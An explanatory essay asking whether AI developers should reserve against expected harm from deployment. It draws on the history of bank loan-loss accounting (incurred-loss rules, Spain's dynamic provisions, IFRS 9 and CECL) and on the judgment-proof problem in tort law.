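# Should AI developers hold forward-looking reserves against expected harm from deployment?

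## What a reserve is and how it differs from capital and insurance

A reserve is an amount that a company charges against its profit now for losses it expects to pay later. Banks hold reserves, called "provisions" or "allowances", against loans they expect borrowers not to repay, and insurers hold them against claims. If AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind held reserves, each would estimate the harm it expects its deployed systems to cause and charge that estimate against current profit instead of waiting for lawsuits.

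The idea comes from banking. Before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, international accounting rules let banks record a loan loss only once there was evidence that it had happened. Critics said this rule delayed bad news, according to the accountants' body ICAEW. Since 2018, a new international standard, IFRS 9, has required banks to record losses they expect. AI developers' accounts have a similar delay. Revenue from a model arrives when customers use it, but an injury, a fraud or a court judgment may come years later, so early profits can look higher than they turn out to be.

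A bank loses its own money when a borrower defaults, but a developer whose AI system helps a thief empty a stranger's bank account loses nothing unless the law makes it pay. A developer's reserve would therefore measure its expected liability, which may be far below the harm it expects its systems to cause.

### Expected loss and incurred loss

An expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $10,000, although the company will actually lose either $1 million or nothing. The figure becomes useful when a company faces many such risks, because good and bad outcomes then roughly average out. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (2005), in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions*, describes lending in these terms. A bank cannot know its losses for a particular year in advance, but it can forecast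 the average. It treats that average as a cost of doing business and covers it through loan pricing and provisions.

Expected-loss and incurred-loss rules differ mostly in when they recognize a loss. Suppose someone lends $100 to each of ten friends and knows from experience that about one friend in ten never pays back. Under an incurred-loss rule, the lender values the loans at $1,000 until something goes wrong, such as one friend losing a job and no longer answering messages, and then lowers the figure to $900. Under an expected-loss rule, the lender writes down $900 on the first day, when all ten friends are still in work and nobody can tell which of them will fail to pay. If one friend does fail to pay, the lender ends up with $900 either way. The expected-loss rule recognizes the loss earlier but requires some guessing, and ICAEW considers the incurred-loss rule more objective and less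 open to manipulation.

An expected-loss rule covers loans the lender has already made, not those it might make next year. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent of a loan is a model it has already released, and the equivalent of default is harm from that model's future use.

Accounting for injuries to other people has not made the same switch, at least in the United States. The US standard goes back to *Statement of Financial Accounting Standards, No. 5, Accounting for Contingencies* (1975), issued by FASB, the body that writes US accounting rules. It covers loss contingencies, which are possible losses, such as lawsuits, whose outcome depends on future events. A company accrues such a loss, meaning it records an amount for it, only if it has probably incurred the liability by the date of its accounts and can reasonably estimate the sum. The excerpts in the PCAOB's *AU Section 337B*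 (1975), a text for auditors, cover a case close to the AI one, in which a company is sued over an accident that happens after the accounts date. An accrual for that suit "would clearly be inappropriate". If the accident happened before that date, the company might have to accrue even if it learned of the claim only afterwards.

The 1975 standard also bars reserves for future catastrophes. Jorgensen and Mano's *FASB Statement No. 5* describes how firms without insurance could previously record an accrual for "self-insurance", until critics objected that casualties do not accrue. The standard ended that practice, and a US developer would be reviving it by charging next year's accidents against this year's profit.

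### Expected harm and expected liability

Even if the rules allowed such a reserve, it would cover only what the developer expects to pay, and the harm can reach much further. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expresses the expected harm from AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, as the product of the probability of failure, the exposure, the agent's authority to act, and how far an error spreads. In its example, an agent places forty orders before anyone looks. The orders affect the vendor, a rival's revenue, the manufacturer's cash and, if the item is safety-critical, the risk to workers. None of these parties took part in the decision to let the agent buy things. Liability can make whoever caused their losses pay for them only if someone can trace the losses to an actor.

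Holding a developer liable for harm from AI is often hard. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that if a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never find out that AI was involved. A victim who does find out must still show that the developer's conduct led to the injury through the model's behaviour. Judges sometimes limit liability for very large losses because they think it unfair or undesirable. Damage to elections or public information rarely involves physical injury or property damage, and harm spread across many victims or jurisdictions is awkward to litigate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that model developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility, and describes it as uncertain whether existing liability law can cope.

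For example, if a hypothetical release will cause $50 million of harm on average, and victims trace, prove and collect a tenth of it from the developer, an accurate reserve is $5 million. Victims or others bear the remaining $45 million. Legal fees and punitive damages raise the developer's figure, but there is no reason to expect them to close the gap. If a legislature made developers liable for more of the harm, the reserve would grow immediately, even though the systems were no more dangerous.

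### What is left for victims when a company fails

In ordinary speech, "reserve" can mean an entry in the accounts, cash held separately, or a company's general financial strength, and people sometimes treat all of these as a substitute for insurance. The example of a small delivery company shows how they differ. The company owns vans and cash worth $10 million and owes a bank $7 million, secured on all its assets. The remaining $3 million is its capital. It expects to pay $200,000 next year to people its vans injure.

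Suppose the accounting rules let the company record a $200,000 reserve. Its reported profit and its capital both fall by $200,000, but its cash doesn't change, and the managers can still spend it on more vans. Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments* reproduces a passage from the US rule explaining that accounting accruals "have no effect on an entity's cash flow" and give no financial protection that the company would lack without them. Deloitte tells companies to avoid the word "reserves" for accruals. An unfunded reserve can still help indirectly, because owners who see a lower profit may take smaller dividends, and lenders get an earlier warning.

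With a funded reserve, the company also moves $200,000 of cash into, for example, a trust that only injured people can draw on, so it cannot spend that money on anything else.

Capital is for years that are worse than average. It is the amount by which a company's assets exceed its debts, not a pot of money, and each loss reduces it until the company is insolvent. The Basel Committee describes bank capital as a buffer against rare peak losses, which a bank cannot fully recover through its prices. The Basel II formula sets capital so that, under its model, losses have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding the buffer in a year. It does not cover the loss of every loan, because the committee considers that too unlikely to justify the cost. Reserves also affect capital. Under the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, the current rule for banks that use their own risk estimates, a bank must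 compare its provisions with its expected losses and deduct any shortfall from its capital.

Insurance moves the loss to another company, up to the limit of the policy. The premium also functions partly as a reserve. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that premiums that reflect risk bring the cost of expected losses forward and spread it over time. The delivery company pays in advance for the losses of an average year, and the insurer covers the additional losses in a bad year.

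Suppose business then goes badly and the company's assets shrink to $7 million. One of its vans hits people waiting for a bus, and a court awards the injured $4 million. The bank has first claim on everything the company still owns.

| What the company had arranged | What the injured people receive |
|---|---|
| A $200,000 reserve in the accounts only | Nothing |
| A $200,000 funded reserve in a trust | $200,000 |
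| An extra $1 million of capital, not yet lost | $1 million |
| Liability insurance with a $5 million limit | $4 million |

The trust pays only if the law protects it from the bank and other creditors, and the insurer pays only if the policy covers the accident. If neither pays, victims depend on whatever money the company has left. "If the money is gone, the money is gone," said Kelli Norfleet, a lawyer quoted on bankrupt oilfield polluters in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026).

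The funded reserve covers so little here because the company sized it for an average year. An insurer can pay $4 million because it collects premiums from many companies whose disasters do not all happen at once. A developer facing a single rare and enormous harm has no such pool, and a fund equal to its expected loss would cover very little of the damage if the harm occurred.

### The judgment-proof problem

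The owners of the delivery company can lose only what they have put into it, however many people the van hits. Economists call a person or company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that this leaves victims short of money and also changes how much risk people take, because someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000.

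Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives a starker case, of a person with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm:

- Expected harm to others: 1% × $1,000,000 = $10,000
- Expected liability of the person who causes it: 1% × $100,000 = $1,000

This person's calculation leaves out nine-tenths of the expected harm. One result is too much risky activity. In Shavell's 1986 example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, only because it cannot lose more than it owns. The other result is too little care. Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* is as small as possible, but a person whose assets *y* are smaller than *h* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead.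 A precaution that costs $500 and cuts the risk from 1% to 0.9% reduces expected harm by $1,000, but it saves the person who would have to buy it only $100 on average, so that person does not buy it. Recording a $10,000 reserve would not change this decision, because the person would still have only $100,000 to lose.

This is the result under strict liability, where whoever causes the harm pays regardless of fault. Shavell found the problem milder under a negligence rule, which makes people pay only if they took less than due care. The $500 precaution then removes all liability, so it is worth taking to avoid an expected bill of $1,000. After the precaution there is still a 0.9% chance of $1 million in harm, which is $9,000 of expected harm, but the careful party's expected liability is zero. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect US courts to apply negligence to AI developers in general, with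 strict liability in some cases. Under negligence, a developer that could count on courts to find it careful would have almost nothing to reserve, even if its systems continued to hurt people.

Judgment-proof parties also have little reason to insure. If someone with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would cover losses they would never have paid themselves. In Shavell's models, compulsory insurance is desirable when insurers can observe how careful their customers are and set premiums accordingly. When insurers can't, cover weakens the incentive to take care, and a minimum asset requirement may work better. But asset requirements exclude some firms that ought to operate. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant with expected losses of about $100,000 and possible losses of several million. Its owner might be willing to pay the $100,000 but lack the assets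 to meet a $2 million requirement.

There is good evidence that the problem occurs in practice. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied oil and gas companies in Texas. A 2001 law required them to buy insurance for damages beyond their own assets, according to the American Economic Association's summary. Small companies' environmental results improved substantially and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

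It is less clear that the same problem drives the largest AI developers. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, tested whether they could pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. On their 2025 finances, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could. Many of the start-ups probably could not, and their victims would have received only part of what the courts awarded. Trout nevertheless concluded that the race for market share and founders' overconfidence distort safety decisions more than limited assets do, and doubted that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for a major accident. Trout calls this an intuition, and the evidence from Texas concerns much smaller firms. Even if Trout is right, the cash would still be available to compensate victims.

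## Why banks waited for losses to occur, 1975 to 2009

For more than thirty years, a bank that expected some of its borrowers to default generally could not record the loss until something had gone wrong. Accounting standard-setters intended this, because they wanted figures that outsiders could check and wanted to prevent banks from hiding profits in their reserves in good years and releasing them in bad ones.

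### How the rule came to cover loans

The 1975 US standard, FAS 5, stops companies from accruing for next year's accidents, and a renumbered version still governs lawsuits. It also covered bank loans under the same two conditions, that a loss be probable and that its amount can be reasonably estimated. In the excerpts reproduced by the PCAOB, "probable" means that the future event confirming the loss is likely to occur, so a loan with a one-in-ten chance of default does not qualify by itself.

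In 1993 FASB added a second standard, FAS 114, for loans that a bank examines one by one. *Loan Loss Reserves, Accounting Constraints, and Bank Ownership Structure* (Balla and Rose, 2011) describes how banks used the two standards together. If a bank found a loan impaired, it valued the loan using the payments it still expected, the loan's market price or the collateral. Otherwise, it put the loan into a pool of similar loans and assessed the pool under FAS 5. In that assessment it could consider its past losses, its lending standards and current economic conditions, but it could not increase the reserve to cover losses from an expected rise in unemployment.

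The international rule, IAS 39, took shape between 1998 and 2003. Camfferman (2015), in *The Emergence of the 'Incurred-Loss' Model for Credit Losses in IAS 39*, argues that people at first did not see a clear choice between incurred and expected losses, and that this confused the debate. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes the international standards, was also hurrying to finish a long agenda before many countries adopted its rules in 2005. Some commenters on its draft could not tell which of the two models it contained.

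The board then decided, for reasons the IFRS Foundation has published, that to record a loss a bank needed objective evidence of an event that had happened after it made the loan. The event also had to have a measurable effect on the payments the bank would receive. "An expectation that unemployment will rise or a recession will occur" did not count. The Irish government later told its parliament in a written answer that the standard ruled out losses expected from future events "no matter how likely" (Oireachtas, 2014).

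One argument for the incurred-loss rule was that banks already cover expected defaults by charging all borrowers slightly more interest. A bank that also records those defaults as a loss on the day it lends arguably counts them twice, and it reports a loss on a loan made on fair terms. Critics of general reserves also complained that the range of reasonable estimates was wide and that setting the figure was sometimes "more of an art than a science". The incurred-loss rule narrowed that range. Hashim, Li and O'Hanlon (2016), in *Expected-Loss-Based Accounting for Impairment of Financial Instruments*, count this as its attraction, because it left managers less room to adjust profits through the reserve.

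The drawback is that lenders collect interest before borrowers default. Hashim and colleagues give the example of a lender that makes five-year loans totalling 1,000 at 10% interest. It expects to receive every payment until the last year, when it will collect about 983 of the 1,100 due, so its expected return is 8% a year. Suppose no borrower shows any sign of trouble before the final year. Under the incurred-loss rule, the lender reports income of 100 in each of the first four years and a loss of about 17 in the fifth. If it instead recognised income at a steady 8%, it would report 80 in the first year, falling to about 73 in the fifth. The total is the same, but the incurred-loss rule makes the lender look more profitable than it is for four years, and the lender can pay out the difference as dividends and bonuses before it reports the loss.

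### SunTrust and the fear of reserving too much

In 1998 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees financial reporting by listed US companies, made a bank reduce its reserves. SunTrust, an Atlanta bank with assets of about $61 billion, was buying a rival, Crestar, for $7.5 billion, and its shareholders could not vote on the deal until the SEC had cleared the filings. The SEC questioned SunTrust's reserves, which delayed the vote planned for 19 November. American Banker's *SEC Review of SunTrust Sends Warning on Loan-Loss Reserves* described the delay as a message to the whole industry about "earnings management".

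A reserve makes earnings management easy. Suppose a bank earns $100 million one year and $20 million the next. If it adds $40 million to its reserve in the first year, on the grounds that times may get worse, and takes the $40 million back in the second, it reports $60 million in both years. Its shareholders see steady profits when profits have fallen by four-fifths. A bank supervisor might consider the same entries prudent, because the bank saved in a good year for a bad one.

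SunTrust gave in to the SEC and cut its provisions by $25 million for 1994, $35 million for 1995 and $40 million for 1996, according to American Banker's *SunTrust Yields In Tug-of-War With SEC Over Loss Reserves*. Its reserve fell from $766 million to $666 million, and its after-tax profits for the three years rose by $61 million. The SEC's chief accountant, Lynn Turner, argued that a well-managed bank with almost no bad loans probably needed a smaller reserve. SunTrust's finance chief maintained that the bank had always followed the rules and said that many of the SEC's questions were about the difference between current and future losses. At the end of September, the reserve was 1.79% of loans, close to the industry average of 1.82%.

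Bank supervisors were alarmed, since they had been urging banks to prepare for a downturn. Keith Newton, an accountant at Grant Thornton, called the banks' position a "catch 22", because accounting rules forbade them to recognize losses before they occurred while regulators wanted them to do so. John Dugan, who headed one of the US bank regulators, was still making the supervisors' case in 2009. In a speech that Balla and Rose quote, he called for banks to build a "war chest" of reserves while times were good.

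Balla and Rose tested how the SEC's action affected other banks. The SEC oversees listed banks but not privately held ones, so they compared the two groups, using more than 500,000 quarterly observations from 13,317 banks between 1992 and mid-2007. After the SunTrust case, listed banks lowered their reserves relative to private banks by about 6% of the median reserve. The fall was 4.4% when the comparison covered only the two years on either side of the case. Over the full period, listed banks' quarterly provisions also fell relative to private banks', by about 41% of the median provision. Balla and Rose conclude that without this change, listed banks would probably have entered the 2007 crisis with substantially higher reserves.

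It is less clear whether investors got more accurate profit figures in return. Banks in the sample tended to provision more when they earned more, but the data cannot show whether this was smoothing or prudence. If the SEC's main effect had been to stop smoothing, the link between earnings and provisions should have weakened most at listed banks. Over the full period, it weakened at private banks instead. Balla and Rose suggest that analysts and disclosure rules may already have kept listed banks from smoothing much.

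An AI developer that reserved for future harm would invite the same suspicion and find it harder to answer, because SunTrust could cite decades of loan losses, its own and other banks', and the developer would have no comparable record.

### Spain's dynamic provisions

Spain tried to get the war chest without giving managers the discretion. From the third quarter of 2000 its banks had to build up a fund in good years and draw on it in bad ones, under a formula that was the same for every bank. Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2012), in *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply*, describe three parts to a bank's charge:

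- a specific provision, *S*, for loans that have already gone bad;
- a general provision in proportion to the growth in lending, *α* × Δ*C*, where Δ*C* is the year's increase in loans;
- a countercyclical provision, *βC* − *S*, where *C* is the bank's total loans and *β* is the average rate of specific provisions over the last lending cycle.

The second and third parts go into the fund. In a good year few loans go bad, *S* is below its average and the third part is positive. In a bad year *S* rises above the average, the third part turns negative and the bank takes money out of the fund to offset the specific provisions. (The fund was an accounting entry, and no bank had to set cash aside.) Adding the three parts together shows what the formula was for:

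*S* + *α*Δ*C* + (*βC* − *S*) = *α*Δ*C* + *βC*

As long as the fund is neither full nor empty, this year's bad loans cancel out, so a sudden rise in defaults does not change the bank's total charge. That charge depends on how much the bank has lent and how fast it is growing.

A hypothetical bank's specific provisions average €6 million a year over a cycle. In a good year, €1 million of loans go bad and its lending grows by €100 million, for which *α* is 1.5%. In a bad year, €15 million of loans go bad and lending does not grow.

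| € million | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Specific provision | 1 | 15 |
| Provision for loan growth | 1.5 | 0 |
| Average minus this year's specific provision | +5 | −9 |
| **Total charge against profit** | **7.5** | **6** |
| Change in the fund | +6.5 | −9 |

Without the fund, the charge would have jumped from €1 million to €15 million. Four such good years put €26 million into the fund, enough for the withdrawals in almost three such bad years. But if the first bad year brought specific provisions of €40 million, the formula would require withdrawing €34 million, and the fund would run out before the end of the year.

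In practice *α* and *β* each had six values, one for each class of loan from safest to riskiest, and regulators set a floor and a ceiling for the fund. When Spain adopted the international standards in 2005, regulators changed the parameters and lowered the ceiling, which on balance loosened the requirement for most banks. The scheme fit poorly with those standards because one of them, IAS 39, did not accept general provisions for unspecified credit risks (Novotny-Farkas, 2016, *The Interaction of the IFRS 9 Expected Loss Approach with Supervisory Rules*).

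In 1999 Spanish banks had the lowest ratio of provisions to loans of any OECD country, but just before the crisis they had one of the highest. Even so, the accumulated fund was only a little over 1% of the banks' assets at the end of 2007.

### What the Spanish fund did for borrowers

During the crisis, the fund limited the fall in banks' profits. Specific provisions rose from around 0.05% of credit to more than 0.5% between 2007 and 2009, but with the fund's help, total provisions rose only from a low of about 0.15% during the boom to about 0.35%.

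Jiménez and colleagues studied whether this made banks lend more. Many firms borrow from several banks at once, so they compared the credit that the same firm received from different banks. This mattered because banks with large funds might have had healthier customers than banks with small ones. If a firm's credit from one bank shrinks more than its credit from another over the same months, the difference has to come from the banks rather than the firm's own troubles. The data came from the Bank of Spain's credit register, which records practically every business loan above €6,000, and covered more than 100,000 firms and 175 banks a year. They applied the comparison to the introduction of the rule in 2000, its loosening in 2005, the arrival of the crisis in 2008, and an emergency change late that year, when regulators cut the floor of the fund from 33% to 10% of the losses latent in banks'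 loans so that banks could use almost all of the fund.

In good times the fund had little effect on anyone but the banks. The banks facing the largest new charges in 2000 cut their lending to a given firm more than other banks did, but within three quarters firms had replaced the credit elsewhere. The firms' assets, jobs and chances of survival did not change. So the fund did little to restrain Spain's credit boom.

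In the crisis, a bank's fund mattered a great deal to its borrowers, because a firm that lost one lender could not easily find another. In the version of their study published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) estimate that a fund larger by one percentage point of a bank's assets raised credit to its borrowers by 9 percentage points, their employment by 6 points and their chance of survival by 1 point. One percentage point was most of the average fund, so these estimates roughly compare a bank with a typical fund to one with almost none. The employment estimate is the least settled of the three, because the 2012 version of the study put it at 2.7%, less than half the later figure. Banks with larger funds were also more willing to take on new customers in the crisis, although they shortened their loans and asked for more collateral.

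Regulators based each bank's requirement on the kinds of loans it had made, so the funds were not assigned at random. The study removes much of the resulting bias by comparing different banks' loans to the same firm, and it also controls for many bank characteristics. These methods cannot remove every difference between banks, but the study is still unusually good evidence that reserves built up before a crisis help a bank's customers during it.

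Spain's reserves did not save its banks, and in 2012 the country borrowed about €41 billion from the euro area's rescue fund to recapitalize them. The formula for the reserves largely explains why they fell short. It was based on average losses over the last lending cycle, and what followed was Spain's worst recession in more than 65 years, with unemployment above 23%. Earlier research on Spain had also found that banks tend to make riskier loans during a boom, so the last cycle's average understated the losses building up in new loans. Finally, the formula capped the reserves, so banks that reached the ceiling stopped adding to them however long the boom lasted.

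A reserve sized for average losses cannot cover a catastrophe, so none of this means that the formula malfunctioned. The harder problem for AI developers is estimating *β*, because they have no earlier cycle to average. Spain could calculate it from a completed lending cycle.

### Banks that delayed more than others

The incurred-loss rule left some room for judgment, so even in the United States some banks recognized losses earlier than others. Two studies used this variation to test whether delay did any harm. Both measured delay by how well a bank's provisions tracked current and upcoming changes in its problem loans, after accounting for past changes.

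Anne Beatty and Scott Liao published the first of these studies, *Do Delays in Expected Loss Recognition Affect Banks' Willingness to Lend?*, in 2011. They found that banks generally lent less in recessions than in expansions, but that the drop was smaller at banks that recognised expected losses sooner. Lending at those banks was also less sensitive to a shortage of capital during a recession. This fits the supervisors' explanation. A bank that has put off recognising losses must recognise them all at once, when its profits are already low. Its capital then falls towards the regulatory minimum, and the quickest way to restore its capital ratio is to stop lending.

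Robert Bushman and Christopher Williams found in *Delayed Expected Loss Recognition and the Risk Profile of Banks* (2015) that, in recessions, banks that were slower to recognize expected losses were at higher risk of a severe fall in their share price, especially if they had little capital. These banks were also more likely to get into trouble at the same time as the rest of the banking sector, which adds to the risk of a system-wide crisis.

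The American results are correlations. A bank that recognizes losses late may also be badly run in other ways, and no rule forced some banks to delay and not others. The Spanish study has a better design because the government changed the rule. Still, the American results are consistent with the Spanish ones, and the American banks all followed the same accounting standard.

### "Too little, too late"

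Many US banks had low reserves when the crisis began. Balla and Rose write that these banks then had to raise provisions so sharply that, for many, the charge exceeded their earnings and reduced their capital. Restoy and Zamil recall that critics of IAS 39 also complained that provisions at banks elsewhere came "too little, too late". The Journal of Accountancy summed up the criticism in late 2009, writing that banks began with an overly optimistic view of their loans and made a large adjustment once something went wrong. Loans typically make up 60% to 70% of a bank's assets, so this optimism affected most of the balance sheet.

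The charge has two parts, and the evidence for them differs. There is little doubt that banks recognized losses late. That an expected-loss rule would have made the crisis milder is less certain. It would have helped only if banks had expected the losses, and Jiménez and colleagues describe the Spanish crisis as mostly unforeseen. A bank that believed in 2006 that house prices would keep rising could have made an honest forecast under an expected-loss rule and still reserved very little. Spain's fund grew anyway because its formula ignored what bankers believed about the future and used the past average. (The pandemic of 2020 later gave the new rules their first large test.)

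Defenders of the old standard replied that banks had applied it more narrowly than it required, and the text of IAS 39 partly supports them. The IASB had decided that a bank should look for losses in groups of loans as well as in single ones. One of the arguments it considered concerned wheat farmers. If the forward price of wheat falls by 10%, and a bank knows from experience that such a fall reduces farmers' payments by 1% over the following year, the bank has evidence of a loss on the group even though no particular farmer has missed a payment. If the farmers owe it $200 million over that year, the loss is $2 million. According to IAS Plus' *Impairment* (2004), the committee that interprets the international standards took a similar view in October 2004, agreeing that a bank should recognize a loss that had occurred by the accounts date, and for which it had objective evidence, even if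 nobody had yet reported it.

Many banks did not go this far. Novotny-Farkas, citing a speech by Hans Hoogervorst, then the IASB's chair, writes that a "very restrictive attitude" could lead a bank to record a loss only just before the borrower defaulted. *Accounting for credit losses* (O'Hanlon, Hashim and Li, 2018) reports evidence cited by American bankers that US banks, under rules much like those in Europe, relied far more than European banks on the idea that losses had happened but had not yet come to light. If banks applied similar rules so differently, the wording alone did not cause the delay. But the IASB did have a reason to favour strictness. It wanted guidance on groups of loans partly to stop banks from using allowances for them as a "cushion for potential future losses", which was also the SEC's worry about SunTrust.

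The reply explains only some of the delay. Even under a generous reading of IAS 39, a bank could recognise loan losses after the price of wheat fell, but not because it forecast a fall. A bank that saw a recession coming in 2007 had to wait for evidence that the recession had affected its borrowers.

The Financial Stability Forum, a group of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, accepted both arguments in its recommendations of April 2009. It wanted the standard-setters to remind banks and auditors that the existing rules required judgment about which losses had occurred, and to reconsider the incurred-loss rule and look at alternatives that used a broader range of credit information. It also asked the Basel Committee to remove features of its capital rules that discouraged banks from provisioning.

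The leaders of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, met in London the same month, during the worst of the crisis. They wanted the accounting bodies to work "urgently with supervisors and regulators" on better rules for valuing assets and providing for losses. Restoy and Zamil remark that it was odd for heads of government to take up such an obscure subject. The IASB published its first proposal for an expected-loss rule that November, and FASB published a different proposal in May 2010.

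## How the two expected-loss rules calculate a provision

In their first proposals, the IASB and FASB agreed that banks should stop waiting for a loss to occur before recording it, but they disagreed about when to record the losses a bank already expects on the day it makes a loan. The IASB wanted banks to record these gradually over the life of the loan, and FASB wanted banks to record them at once. The boards had promised in 2002 to make their standards compatible, and they tried to settle the difference until 2012, but each ended up with its own rule.

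### Why the boards could not agree

The IASB's November 2009 proposal treated expected losses as a reduction in interest, so from the first year a lender would have reported the return it expected after losses. It would have recorded a separate loss only if its expectations got worse. According to Hashim and colleagues, commenters on the draft recognized that this matched the economics of lending. But banks would have had to predict the size and date of missing payments, revise those predictions at every reporting date, and connect their risk systems to their accounting systems at great cost. Investors also liked to see interest and loan losses on separate lines.

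FASB's May 2010 proposal aimed for a reserve that would cover every loss a bank expected over the remaining life of its loans. Banks were to assume that the economy would stay as it was on the reporting date. Commenters objected that reserves would then be too low at the top of a boom and too high at the bottom of a recession. FASB received more than 2,800 letters, about 2,000 of them from banks, and later dropped the assumption.

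In January 2011 the boards proposed a compromise. A bank would have recorded all expected losses on its "bad book" of troubled loans. On its other loans, it would have recorded either a share of lifetime losses in proportion to the loans' age or the losses it could foresee over at least the next twelve months, whichever was larger. Later that year the boards replaced this proposal with three "buckets", which worked much as IFRS 9 does now.

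Many Americans disliked the buckets. They thought the test for moving a loan between buckets was vague, and that managers could time the moves to manage earnings. Some said the test brought back the old loss trigger. Investors told FASB that they saw no point in recording different amounts depending on when a default might happen. In July 2012 FASB returned to its original idea, and that December it published the proposal that became CECL. The IASB also consulted, found that most respondents wanted to separate loans that had deteriorated from loans that had not, and kept the buckets.

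Hashim and colleagues trace part of the split to bank supervision. US law ties the accounts that banks file with their regulators to the accounting standards, so people who want banks to hold large reserves may have more reason to press FASB for them than to press the IASB.

The IASB issued its final rule, IFRS 9, in July 2014, and it took effect on 1 January 2018. FASB approved CECL in June 2016 by five votes to two. CECL applied to the larger listed US companies from 2020, and FASB postponed it to 2023 for everyone else.

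### The three estimates behind an expected loss

Banks commonly calculate an expected loss from three estimates. The probability of default is the chance that the borrower fails to pay as agreed. The loss given default is the share of the debt that the bank would lose after selling any collateral. The exposure is the amount the borrower would owe at default. For a single year, the bank multiplies the three. Hashim and colleagues take an example from the guidance to IFRS 9, in which a loan of 1,000,000 has a 0.5% chance of default in the next year and a loss given default of 25%. The expected loss is therefore 1,250.

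Over the life of a loan, the bank adds up the years and discounts each one, because a loss in five years costs less today than a loss tomorrow:

Expected loss = Σ (*PD*ₜ × *LGD*ₜ × *EAD*ₜ) / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

*PD*ₜ is the bank's current estimate of the probability that the borrower will default in year *t*. *LGD*ₜ and *EAD*ₜ are the loss given default and the exposure in that year, and *r* is the loan's original interest rate, adjusted for fees.

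Suppose a bank makes $100 million of five-year loans that borrowers repay in full at the end. The bank expects 1% of the loans to default each year, and it expects to lose 40% of the debt on those that do. Its expected loss is therefore $0.4 million a year, or $2 million over five years. Discounting at 5% reduces the total to about $1.73 million.

Neither standard requires banks to use this formula. IFRS 9 does require discounting, so a bank can have a credit loss even when it expects a borrower to pay in full but late. CECL lets a bank use simpler methods, such as multiplying its loan balance by the rate at which similar loans went bad in the past.

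### IFRS 9's three stages

Under IFRS 9, the size of the provision depends on what has happened to the loan since the bank made it. The IASB's *IFRS 9 Financial Instruments* (2014), a summary by its staff, divides loans into three stages:

- Stage 1 holds loans whose risk has not increased significantly. The bank records 12-month expected losses.
- Stage 2 holds loans whose risk has increased significantly. The bank records lifetime expected losses.
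- Stage 3 holds loans that are already impaired, for example because the borrower has defaulted. The bank still records lifetime losses, but it now calculates its interest income on the loan after subtracting the provision.

On a $1 million loan at 6% with a $400,000 provision, the bank's reported interest falls from $60,000 a year in stage 2 to $36,000 in stage 3.

The 12-month measure is the total of the payments the bank expects to lose if a borrower defaults within the next year, multiplied by the probability of such a default. It includes payments due after the year ends. If a borrower defaults in month eleven, for example, most of the missed payments may fall years later. Loans that the bank thinks will default soon belong in a later stage, so the measure is not an estimate of the losses on those loans.

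The IASB chose twelve months of expected losses as a workable stand-in for its 2009 proposal, under which a bank would have spread the losses it expected from the start across the life of the loan. There is no economic reason for the cutoff at twelve months.

### When a loan moves to stage 2

The test for stage 2 compares the risk of default over the loan's remaining life with the risk the bank accepted when it made the loan. A loan to a risky start-up can therefore stay in stage 1 for years if the start-up's risk doesn't increase. A loan to a solid manufacturer moves to stage 2 after the manufacturer loses its biggest customer, even if the manufacturer is still the safer borrower. The IASB reasons that the start-up's high interest rate compensates the lender for the risk, while the manufacturer's low rate no longer does, and that this shortfall is the lender's economic loss.

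The test considers only the chance of default, not the amount the bank would lose, so a loan with excellent collateral can move to stage 2 even if the bank expects to recover nearly all of it.

IFRS 9 sets no numerical threshold for a "significant" increase in risk, but banks must presume one has occurred once a payment is more than 30 days late, unless they can show otherwise. The IASB regards this as the latest point at which a loan should leave stage 1 and expects most loans to do so before the borrower misses a payment. However, a bank may leave a loan in stage 1 if its risk is still low in absolute terms, as with an investment-grade bond.

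A bank can also move loans as a group. In the IASB's example, a lender with home loans across a country learns that one region is in economic trouble. It moves all the loans in that region to stage 2, although it can't yet tell which homeowners will default.

Banks have to work out the remaining details of the test themselves. According to *Financial stability implications of IFRS 9* (2017), a report by the ESRB, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system, movements between stages 1 and 2 depend critically on how each bank applies the test in practice. An AI developer that reserved in stages would have to invent its own test and decide, for instance, whether a newly published way around a model's safeguards counts as a significant increase in risk.

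### Weighting several forecasts

IFRS 9 requires a probability-weighted estimate based on a range of possible outcomes. In practice, banks usually calculate the loss under several economic scenarios and average them. Suppose the bank with $100 million of loans gives these figures for lifetime losses:

| Scenario | Probability | Loss ($ million) | Probability × loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
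| Strong growth | 20% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Most likely forecast | 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Recession | 30% | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| **Weighted estimate** | | | **2.8** |

The weighted estimate is $0.8 million higher than the loss in the most likely forecast, because a recession adds far more to losses than strong growth removes.

CECL has no such requirement. FASB's 2012 draft would have required every estimate to reflect both the possibility of a loss and the possibility of no loss. Commenters feared that this would require complex models and force banks to record losses on loans so well secured that nobody expected any. The final rule, published with the board's reasons in FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2016-13* (2016), instead requires banks to assess similar loans together. A bank may expect each of a thousand borrowers to repay and still expect some losses across the group.

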